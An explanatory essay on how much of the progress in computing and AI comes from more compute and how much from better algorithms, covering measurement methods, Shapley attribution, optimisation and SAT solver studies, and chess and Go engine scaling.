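# Why the share of progress due to compute and to algorithms differs across AI domains

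## What does it mean to say that compute or algorithms produced a share of progress?

Computer systems improve partly because people run them on more powerful machines and partly because they find better methods. A few studies have tried to estimate how much each contributed in a given field, and their results differ widely. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs, while Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, credited better algorithms with about 70% of an early period of progress in image classification.

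The two percentages may reflect a real difference between chess and image classification, but they also measure different things. The chess percentage measures how closely a straight line fits data on programs from six decades, while the image classification percentage is a share of the gain from one neural network to a later one.

### The inputs and their units

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a machine performs to train a system (training compute) or to run the finished system (inference compute). An algorithm is the procedure that turns those operations into a result. Examples include the rule a chess program uses to pick which moves to examine, and the layout of a neural network and the method for training it. Machine learning has a third input, the data a system learns from. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) names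 algorithms, data and compute as the three factors behind the advance of AI.

Algorithmic progress means better performance from the same compute, or the same performance from less compute. Researchers seldom observe it directly. Many estimate how much improvement the growth of compute would explain and label the rest algorithmic, so gains from cleaner or better chosen training data are often counted as algorithmic too. Anson Ho calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" for this reason in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

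An algorithmic improvement is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to have the same effect. If a new training method reaches the old method's score with a quarter of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a laboratory that adopts the new method and also buys ten times as much compute raises its effective compute fortyfold. Hernandez and Brown made this calculation for the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the growth in compute, about 300,000-fold, by an estimated 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, a figure they describe as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

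The fortyfold calculation assumes that the new method saves three quarters of the compute at every scale, but the saving may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that training with the new algorithm on compute C/f(C) matches training with the old algorithm on compute C. The improvement is scale-invariant if f is the same for every C and scale-dependent if f changes with C. The paper compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

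Scale dependence also means that two definitions of algorithmic progress can give different values. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes how much less compute the new algorithms need to match the old results from how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match the new results. The two are equal if f is constant. If f rises with compute, the second is larger, because the old algorithms would have to run at a larger scale, where they are even less efficient relative to the new ones. People often treat the two quantities as one, and there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

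### Four ways of measuring

The most direct way to separate the two contributions is the cross-era test, in which researchers run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared two decades of optimisation software in this way. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did the same for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. It compared modern solvers running on a 1999 Pentium III with solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server, allowing each 900 seconds per problem. Such tests measure performance directly instead of estimating it from a trend, but they limit which problems and solvers can be compared. The problems had to be small enough for the old computer yet hard enough to be a useful test on the new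 one, the source code of some old solvers was lost, and parallel solvers were left out because the old hardware could not run them on any scale. The SAT paper also acknowledges that the effects of hardware and algorithms can never be fully separated, since programmers write new code to exploit the features of new chips.

Re-implementation counts operations, so differences in hardware don't affect the result. The researcher picks a threshold, a level of performance that an earlier system reached, and trains newer designs until they reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes the network needed. AlexNet's total divided by the later network's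 total is the compute-equivalent gain at that threshold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the size of adjustments during training, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The choice of threshold matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the pace of progress can differ by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one, because an early design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a recent score. Re-implementation gives only a multiple, and converting it to a share of progress requires a separate figure for the growth of compute.

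A third approach starts from published results. The researcher collects many systems with their dates, sizes and scores, and fits an equation that links them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a form that, in its simplest version, reads

L = A/(N′)^α + B/(D′)^β, where N′ = N·e^(at) and D′ = D·e^(bt).

L is the language model's error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a reference date. A, B, α, β, a and b are constants estimated by fitting the equation to data. N′ and D′ are "effective" model size and data, which grow over time even if N and D stay the same. This growth represents algorithmic progress. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth of effective compute can be calculated from the growth rates of N′ and D′.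 Researchers can then use the equation to estimate how an old design would have performed with newer amounts of compute, an experiment nobody ran, and divide the total gain between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, which are explained below.

This method covers long periods and does not depend on one threshold, but it relies heavily on dates. It counts any improvement over time that is not due to size as algorithmic, and Ho and colleagues say they cannot separate better data from better use of data. The equation also gives every laboratory the same quality of software on the same date, which is false. Because compute and algorithms both advanced year after year, the data contain few cases of one changing without the other.

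Regression of performance on compute is the simplest of the four. Thompson and colleagues fitted lines of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so that b is the improvement that goes with each tenfold increase in compute. They then read off R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. The reasoning comes from economics, where a production function expresses output as the product of labour, capital and a multiplier A that soaks up whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained. Thompson and colleagues added computing power as an input of its own, argued that labour and other capital had changed little by comparison, and so left algorithms in the residual. That is where the 88% for chess comes from, with 12% left over for everything else.

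An R² of 88% can overstate how much of the progress compute caused. Suppose that in some field compute doubles every year and programmers' ideas separately add a steady 50 points a year. Log compute and the programmers' contribution would rise together, so the line would fit almost perfectly and the regression would attribute all the progress to compute. Thompson and colleagues respond that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more compute improves results. The US weather agency, for instance, lets a forecast model run longer than usual and checks whether the forecast gets better. Such tests show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for the whole historical slope, and Thompson and colleagues themselves attribute the gains in weather forecasting to computing power together with the algorithms needed to harness it. The residual is best read as the part of progress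 that did not move in step with compute.

### Why the order of change matters

Even a perfect experiment might not give a single answer for how much of a gain came from compute. Suppose an old program on an old computer solves 10 of the 200 problems on a test. The old program on a new computer solves 20, a new program on the old computer solves 40, and the new program on the new computer solves 110. The total gain is 100 problems, but the new computer adds 10 with the old program and 70 with the new one, so its share depends on which program is used to measure it.

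The split depends on which change comes first, even though the computers and programs are the same in both cases. If the computer changes first, the score rises from 10 to 20, and the new program then raises it to 110, so the computer gets 10% of the credit and the program 90%. If the program changes first, the score rises from 10 to 40, and the new computer then raises it to 110, so the program gets 30% and the computer 70%.

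| Order of change | Problems credited to the computer | Problems credited to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer first | 10 | 90 |
| Program first | 70 | 30 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 40 | 60 |

Problems that need both changes make it hard to divide the credit. The new computer alone adds 10 solved problems and the new program alone adds 30. The remaining 60 need both, and all of them are credited to whichever change is made last.

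The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Here it credits the computer with 40 problems and the program with 60, which splits the 60 disputed problems evenly between them. With three inputs, such as compute, data and algorithms, there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu defend the rule as the only one that combines certain desirable properties, such as shares that add up to the whole gain and equal credit for inputs that play the same part. Those are good reasons to prefer it to an arbitrary order, but the even split is a convention, and no measurement could show that 30 of the disputed problems are due to the computer.

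The effect can be just as large with real software. Fichte and colleagues report results for all four combinations of old and new solvers and machines in their contest. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 of 200 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while CaDiCaL, from 2019, solved 98 and 190. Calculated from these counts, the hardware's share of the gain is 3% if it changes first and 79% if it changes last. The average of the two, the Shapley value, is 41%. If Grasp is replaced with siege, a 2003 solver that solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, the hardware's Shapley share becomes 48%. Averaging therefore removes the dependence on order, but the result still depends on which old program is used as the baseline.

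Improvements can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other, in which case the input that changes first gets more of the credit. Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of overlap among algorithmic improvements. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

The order in which gains are counted doesn't matter if each multiplies speed by the same factor with or without the other. If a new computer makes every calculation 4 times faster and a new program makes it 8 times faster on any machine, together they make it 32 times faster, which is five doublings. The computer supplied two of the five (40%) and the program three (60%). Shares of effective compute are based on this kind of count, so they also assume that the gains multiply in this way.

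### Shares and rates

Counting in doublings also shows that the algorithms' share of progress depends on how fast compute grows as well as how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms double effective compute g times a year and physical compute doubles h times a year, the algorithms' share of the growth is g/(g + h). If algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year, the algorithms' share is one half when physical compute also doubles once a year, but one quarter when physical compute doubles three times a year, even though algorithms improve at the same rate in both cases.

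Hernandez and Brown found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, faster than the Moore's law trend in hardware. Yet the 25-fold efficiency gain makes up only about a fifth of the doublings in their 7.5-million-fold combined gain from algorithms and compute (calculated from their numbers), because spending on large training runs increased compute far faster than better chips alone could have. For language models, Ho and colleagues found that the share due to algorithms shrank over time, with no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress. They favour the explanation that investment in compute accelerated.

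The share also depends on which quantity is being divided. Ho and colleagues estimated, by rough extrapolation, that from 2014 to 2023 algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 and physical compute multiplied it by about a million, so algorithms accounted for some 42% of the doublings in effective compute. They also took pairs of actual models and used Shapley values to divide the fall in prediction error from one model to the other between algorithms and compute. By that measure, algorithms' share was between 5% and 40%.

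## How much did better algorithms speed up classical computing problems?

Classical computing problems have exact answers, so progress on them is easier to measure than progress in language or vision. If two programs both find the right answer, the faster one is better. Most of the evidence comes from four problems.

Linear programming (LP) means finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of running a group of factories. The cost and the constraints (materials, hours, demand) must all be written as sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds the rule that some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A formula with 100 variables has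 2^100 possible choices, far too many to try one by one. Integer factoring means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given number.

No known method is fast on every MILP or SAT problem, but programs still solve many of the problems that come up in practice. According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), researchers were routinely solving real MILP problems with thousands of variables by the end of the 1990s.

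### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Koch and colleagues compared the leading commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of about 2020. For each problem, they used the fastest time from any solver in each period, because which solver is fastest varies a lot between problems.

One study estimated the hardware gain by running old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. The modern machine was 21 times faster on average across 33 linear programming (LP) problems, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times, and about 20 times faster on average in a second test on network-flow problems. The study then estimated the algorithmic gain by running old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on LP and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). Multiplying by the hardware gain gives total speed-ups of about 180 times for LP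 and 1,000 times for MILP.

The new solvers never ran on the old machine because their current versions don't support 32-bit computers. The experiment therefore changes the hardware first and the software second, and it can't show how much the new methods would have gained on a Pentium III. The new solvers could also use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain depends on hardware that the old programs could not use.

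The average speedups of 9 and 50 cover only problems that both generations of solvers solved within 24 hours. That was 56 of 60 LP problems but only 105 of 339 MILP problems. The 2017 edition of MIPLIB, a public collection of MILP test cases, has 240 problems, and no old solver could solve 149 of them within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds (geometric mean) on these 149.

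There is no neutral way to include problems with unfinished runs in the average speed-up. Counting each unfinished run as taking the full time allowed gives a speed-up of 37 on the 2017 collection with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each as ten times the 24-hour limit gives 1,647. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the 50-fold gain separately from the number of newly solvable problems, and they say the 50-fold figure considerably underestimates algorithmic progress.

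MILP gained more than LP partly because newer MILP solvers examine far fewer cases. A solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the problem as an LP. If the answer includes 2.4 warehouses, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 2 and another with at least 3, and repeats this for each case. It can drop any case that can't beat the best whole-number answer so far. Newer solvers examine fewer cases because they find good whole-number answers sooner and add constraints that rule out fractional answers.

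On one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III examined 28,354 cases in about 32 hours, while a new solver on the modern machine examined one case and took 2.7 seconds. On another problem, the number of cases fell only from about 467,000 to 193,000, and hardware and software together gave a 57-fold speedup. Solving a linear program (LP) doesn't require a search through cases, so better algorithms can't speed it up by reducing their number. Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress on LP since 2001 as quite limited.

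Earlier studies reported much larger speed-ups. Robert Bixby, a developer of the CPLEX and Gurobi solvers, concluded in 2002 that machines and algorithms had each made linear programming about a thousand times faster. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote the mathematician Martin Grötschel's still larger claim about one production-planning model, which would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks this example was very likely chosen to show a large speed-up.

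The shares differ much less than the multiples. The last column below is calculated from the published factors, counting gains in doublings.

| Comparison | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 1987 to 2001 (Bixby) | about 1,000× | about 1,000× | 50% |
| One planning model, 1988 to 2003 (Grötschel) | about 1,000× | about 43,000× | 61% |
| LP, 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | about 20× | about 9× | 42% |
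| MILP, 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | about 20× | about 50× | 57% |

The treatment of unsolved problems also affects the longest record for MILP, which comes from the solver CPLEX. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions on the same hardware and found an average speed-up of 67.9-fold. Grace used Bixby's tests of successive versions over the same years and concluded that speed had roughly doubled every year, which would be a gain of about 65,000-fold over the 16 years.

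Most of the gap probably comes from problems that the 1991 version could not finish. It solved 15% of 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds, while the 2007 version solved 67%. A direct comparison counts the old version's time on each unfinished problem as 30,000 seconds, which understates how slow it was. Comparing each version with the next can capture more of the gain on hard problems, because a hard problem enters the comparison once some version can solve it.

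Bixby's longer record covers 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi. Hernandez and Brown caution that he had an incentive to show large gains because he was chief executive of the company that makes Gurobi. They also note that the time limit in his tests favoured the older solvers, which would make his estimate too low.

The set of leading solvers has changed since these studies. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists newer ones such as COPT, Alibaba's MindOpt and Huawei's OptVerse, and some of the newer solvers rank near the top of Hans Mittelmann's benchmarks. Those benchmarks compare current solvers with each other, so they don't separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress.

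### Satisfiability

The SAT contest by Fichte and colleagues is a more complete cross-era test because they ran both generations of solver on both machines. The Shapley shares calculated earlier used the 2020 version of the study. In a 2021 revision, Fichte and colleagues checked the solvers' answers and removed Grasp, which had a bug that made its behaviour unpredictable, and zChaff, which gave nine wrong answers. The 41% hardware share calculated from Grasp's results is therefore unreliable.

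The revised results, again out of 200 problems, are as follows.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 92 problems on average, and old solvers on the new machine solved 91. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. The averages are just as consistent with a roughly equal split, since hardware's Shapley share is 49% (calculated from the table). Hardware comes out slightly ahead if the count includes every problem that at least one solver in a group solved, with 134 for the old solvers on the new machine and 124 for the new solvers on the old machine.

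The choice of solver also matters. MapleSat19 won a major SAT competition in 2019 but solved far fewer problems on the old machine than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

Most of the algorithmic gain comes from a change around 2000. Earlier solvers set variables one at a time, worked out what each choice implied, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. This approach is called DPLL, after its inventors. Its successor, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), also works out which combination of choices caused the contradiction and adds a rule against it, so the solver doesn't repeat that combination elsewhere in the search.

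Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented both methods in the same plain style without hardware-specific tricks. His basic DPLL program solved 6 problems on both the old machine and the new one, while his basic CDCL program solved 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Twenty years of faster hardware therefore let the CDCL program solve 68 more problems but did not increase the number the DPLL program solved, at least on this test set and with the contest's time limit.

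SAT solvers kept getting faster after the move to CDCL. Grace looked at 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, and found that the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. The organisers used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009 but changed it in 2011, so some of the later gain may come from the newer machines. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had first taken less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that had first taken more than 100 seconds.

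### Why the gain grows with problem size

For some algorithms, simple arithmetic shows why larger or harder problems gain more from better algorithms. Computer scientists describe an algorithm's running time by how its number of steps grows with the input size, n. An algorithm takes O(n²) time if, for large inputs, its number of steps stays below some constant times n². If the steps grow in proportion to n², doubling the input roughly quadruples the work.

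One classical problem is finding the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list. In the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, the answer is 4, 2, which sums to 6. The obvious method adds up every possible run separately, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Keeping a running total as each run is extended avoids repeating additions and cuts the work to the order of n² steps. A method that splits the list in half and combines the results takes about n log n steps.

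The best method, which Joseph Kadane found in 1982, reads the list once and so takes about n steps. It tracks the largest sum of any run that ends at the current number and starts over whenever that sum falls below zero. The table gives each method's gain over the obvious one, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Gain for 1,000 numbers | Gain for 1,000,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| n² steps | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
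| n log n steps | about 100,000× | about 50 billion× |
| n steps | 1,000,000× | 1 trillion× |

The gain of n² in the last row is n³ divided by n. At a billion steps a second, the obvious method would take about 32 years to process a million numbers, while Kadane's algorithm would take a thousandth of a second.

A computer that is 1,000 times faster gives the same 1,000-fold speedup for a list of any length, while the speedup from Kadane's method grows with the length of the list. When the two are combined, Kadane's method accounts for two thirds of the doublings in speed for a list of 1,000 numbers and four fifths for a list of a million. The share of progress due to algorithms can therefore rise just because people work on larger problems. Gundlach and colleagues measured this kind of scale-dependent improvement in language models, but here the formula follows from the algorithms themselves.

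### Progress across 113 families of algorithms

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used Grötschel's planning model to support a claim that algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tested whether that example was typical.

"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. It counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly with problem size, for instance as n log n instead of n². It then compares each family's average yearly improvement at a given problem size with a standard measure of processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

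About half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a problem that once took exponential time became solvable in polynomial time (a fixed power of the input size). The rest fell in between, and whether they improved faster than hardware depended strongly on the input size.

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
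|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms overtook gains from hardware only when the problem size reached about a trillion. The presidential council's claim therefore holds for some problems, but not for the typical textbook algorithm at ordinary problem sizes.

Discoveries also slowed. In the 1970s researchers found 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, and both rates fell afterward. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the remaining improvements were harder to find, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods, which the study leaves out. Kadane's algorithm, for example, is at its theoretical limit because any correct program has to read every number in the list, so no later method can reduce the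 growth below n.

This way of counting can miss large practical gains. Sherry and Thompson count no effective improvement when a family moves from one exponential-time algorithm to another, because large cases remain out of reach in the worst case. Known exact methods for SAT and MILP still take exponential time in the worst case, so their gains since 2000 would count as zero, even though Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold speed-up for MILP.

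Worst-case measures can also overstate progress, because an algorithm with a better worst case may be useless in practice. The ellipsoid method for linear programming guarantees an answer in polynomial time, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily. Researchers got far better results from versions of the simplex method, which lack that guarantee. Some matrix multiplication methods that are fast in theory have such large constant factors that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked for this problem by reconstructing step counts for 65% of the algorithm families they studied, and including the constants made almost no difference to the measured gains.

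### Grace's overall estimate and the case of factoring

Grace reviewed six areas: SAT, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes MILP) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If these gains make up all the progress, algorithms account for a third to a half of it.

Grace based that range on her judgement of very uneven evidence. For simulations of magnetic fusion, she used a chart showing that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally, from a report apparently written to argue for more funding. According to the same report, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped them up a further ten-million-fold. Algorithms would then account for 70% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude,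 which is well above her general range.

Progress in factoring is well documented, but there is no reliable estimate of how much came from compute and how much from algorithms. The largest number that researchers had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by around 2010, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. But the record attempts had no fixed time limit, and the processor time they used, roughly adjusted for faster chips, rose about 10,000-fold after 1990. Some of that increase came from using more machines or running them for longer. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Grace needed to know either how many digits each generation of methods could factor with the same amount of compute or how quickly the work grows with each extra digit, but she found no good figure for either.

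## How much of the rise of chess and Go programs came from faster computers?

Estimates of hardware's share of progress in computer chess range from less than a third to 88%. The highest estimate comes from a regression by Thompson and colleagues. Most of the lower ones come from comparisons that hold either the program or the computer fixed.

Researchers measure a game program by its results against opponents, usually on the Elo scale. A difference in Elo points predicts the expected score between two players. If a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

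1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. That is about 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

A chess program picks a move by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves and evaluating the positions they lead to. A faster computer examines more positions in the time allowed, while a better algorithm skips moves that aren't worth examining or evaluates each position more accurately.

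### The regressions and what they measure

Thompson and colleagues' chess data run from a program that Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM mainframe in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against humans, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. For Go, they inferred each program's strength from the rank of its human opponent and the size of any handicap. They had very little information on the compute that early Go programs used, so their Go regression starts in 1990.

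| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute | 242 | 246 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| R² using the logarithm of Elo | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Thompson and colleagues treat R² as the share of progress due to compute, which gives 88% for chess and 49% for Go. By the same method, they attribute to compute 73 to 94% of the improvement in US temperature forecasts and, after removing the time trend from the drilling data, 85% of the improvement in BP's success at finding offshore oil. They conclude that in most of the fields they studied, compute mattered at least as much as all other factors combined.

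But R² measures how closely the programs cluster around the fitted line. It falls when programs with the same compute differ in strength, even if compute drove all the growth in strength over the years. Go programs were typically about 400 Elo from their line and chess programs about 180, which is why Go's R² is so much lower. R² also depends on the scale used for strength. Taking the logarithm of Elo raises Go's R² by 14 percentage points and lowers that of chess by 8, even though the underlying data are the same.

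To estimate compute's share of the growth, we can multiply the yearly increase in compute by the Elo gain associated with it. In chess, compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and each order of magnitude was associated with 242 Elo. That gives 34 Elo a year, about 90% of the actual yearly gain of 37.6. In Go, 0.29 orders of magnitude a year times 246 Elo gives 71 of the 84 Elo gained yearly, or about 85%. These shares are calculated from the paper's numbers, and the one for Go is rough because the 84 Elo a year covers the period since the 1970s, while the compute data start in 1990. Still, the two games look much more alike on this measure than on R², which is 88% for chess and 49% for Go.

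The 90% and 85% figures don't show what caused the gains either, because the slope of a regression on compute alone also includes the effect of any algorithmic progress that rose in step with compute. In Go, the two clearly advanced together at times. Around 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many continuations of the game. In 2008, the creators of the program MoGo adopted the method and moved to supercomputers. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined new methods with roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

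Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in part. In their conclusion, they credit half or more of all improvement to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". With that qualification, the 88% covers compute plus an unknown amount of algorithmic progress. Their measure of compute in chess also includes some software progress, because it counts the positions a program examines per second. Making the code run twice as fast doubles that number on the same computer.

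In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues try to remove the shared trend by comparing changes from one observation to the next. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute drops from 242 to 93 Elo in chess and from 246 to 209 in Go, and R² drops to 0.03 and 0.24, respectively. They call this a demanding test because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. The chess test is also very noisy, with a typical error of almost 1,800 Elo, so it is weak evidence about the true effect. The Go result is more informative and suggests that compute mattered a great deal.

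### Holding the program or the machine fixed

Measuring how much the same program gains on a faster machine is a better way to find hardware's share. When the Deep Blue team planned their hardware, they expected about 200 Elo from each tenfold increase in speed. At the historical growth rate of compute, that comes to 28 Elo a year, or 74% of the total gain. Chess programmers often use a rule of thumb of 70 Elo per doubling, which would put hardware's share at 87%. These calculations suggest that Thompson and colleagues' figure may be roughly right for the whole period since 1957, even though R² is the wrong way to get it.

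Grace used a similar approach. According to Hernandez and Brown, she took published estimates of the Elo gain from a hardware doubling, then credited software with any improvement that Moore's law didn't explain. Hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both chess and Go, according to AI Impacts' collection of sources, *Trends in algorithmic progress*, though the data were noisy.

Adamczewski (2022) studied how chess engines improved with clock speed held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he found hardware roughly twice as important as software, which means hardware accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

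It is hard to tell how much of a rating gain came from faster hardware when both the program and the computer changed. The thread *Progress over the last 18 years* (2025), on the chess programming forum TalkChess, includes figures from a Swedish rating list. Shredder 7, the best program on a 450 MHz computer, is rated 2691 Elo, and Hiarcs 14, the best on a 1.2 GHz computer, is rated 3095. If each doubling of clock speed adds 70 Elo, the faster clock would explain only about 100 of the 404 points between them. The rest must come from better software and other improvements in the chips.

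The gain from doubling compute also varies with how much compute a program already has. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, ran Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, against copies of itself that had half as much time. He started with the engine at a rating of 3302 and repeated this with less and less time. Each row of the table covers a sixteenfold cut in compute, and the last column is calculated from his results.

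| Positions examined per move | Elo lost | Elo per tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 | 81 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 403 | 335 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 899 | 747 |

The regression's 242 Elo is an average over a curve like this one. Hardware should therefore account for a larger share of progress over the six decades since 1957 than over the last of those decades, if programmers kept adding points at a similar pace.

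How quickly the curve flattens depends on the engine. Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained at least 70 Elo per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain had dropped below 70 Elo by about 1 million. Matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the losses in the table may be too large.

### Christiano's two-sided test

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure software progress in chess from both ends. He described it in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. The idea is to take a leading engine from an earlier period and a modern one, each with the hardware typical of its time, and play two matches:

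- The old engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- The new engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine might win the first match with 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware's compute to compete in the second match. Software progress would then be worth a factor of 100 by the first measure and 10,000 by the second.

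Christiano wanted to match old and new engines on both old and modern hardware because he distinguishes software that is better at any scale from software that is better suited to bigger computers. The match on old hardware measures improvement on the task the old engine was designed for. The match on modern hardware also includes adaptation to large amounts of compute, which the old programmers had no reason to plan for. But the match on old hardware can understate progress if programmers have stopped trying to make engines play well on slow machines.

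In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) imitated older computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine. He estimated that the program would play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue used 480 specialised chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Thompson and colleagues cite the 486 result, but Hippke revised it in 2021 using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish examined on real machines.

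According to the revised estimate, a home computer could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level as early as 1997. Ordinary chess programs reached that level on home computers around 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress. In the 2020 version, Hippke estimated that better software reduced the compute needed by two to three orders of magnitude. He kept memory constant in those tests, which may be unrealistic for the oldest machines, but he also ran Stockfish unchanged, and an engine rewritten for a 1990s processor might do better.

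For the second match, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) used Rebel 6.0, from a series of programs that ranked among the strongest from 1980 to 2005. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. A score of zero doesn't show how much weaker Rebel was or how much extra compute it would have needed, and Hippke lacked a computer powerful enough to find out.

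He then compared two versions of the same engine, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the best desktop processor for under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. The 8-fold hardware speedup is three doublings and the 32-fold saving from better software is five, so by this calculation hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or about 38%.

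Hippke's own percentages are shares of the Elo gain instead. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions is 379 points on a rating list that includes many other engines, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's matches between its own versions. Hardware therefore explains 50% of the gap by the first measure and 30% by the second. Hippke ran only games of about 30 seconds or less. He also tested the new hardware only with the old program, so there is no result for changing the software first and no Shapley value.

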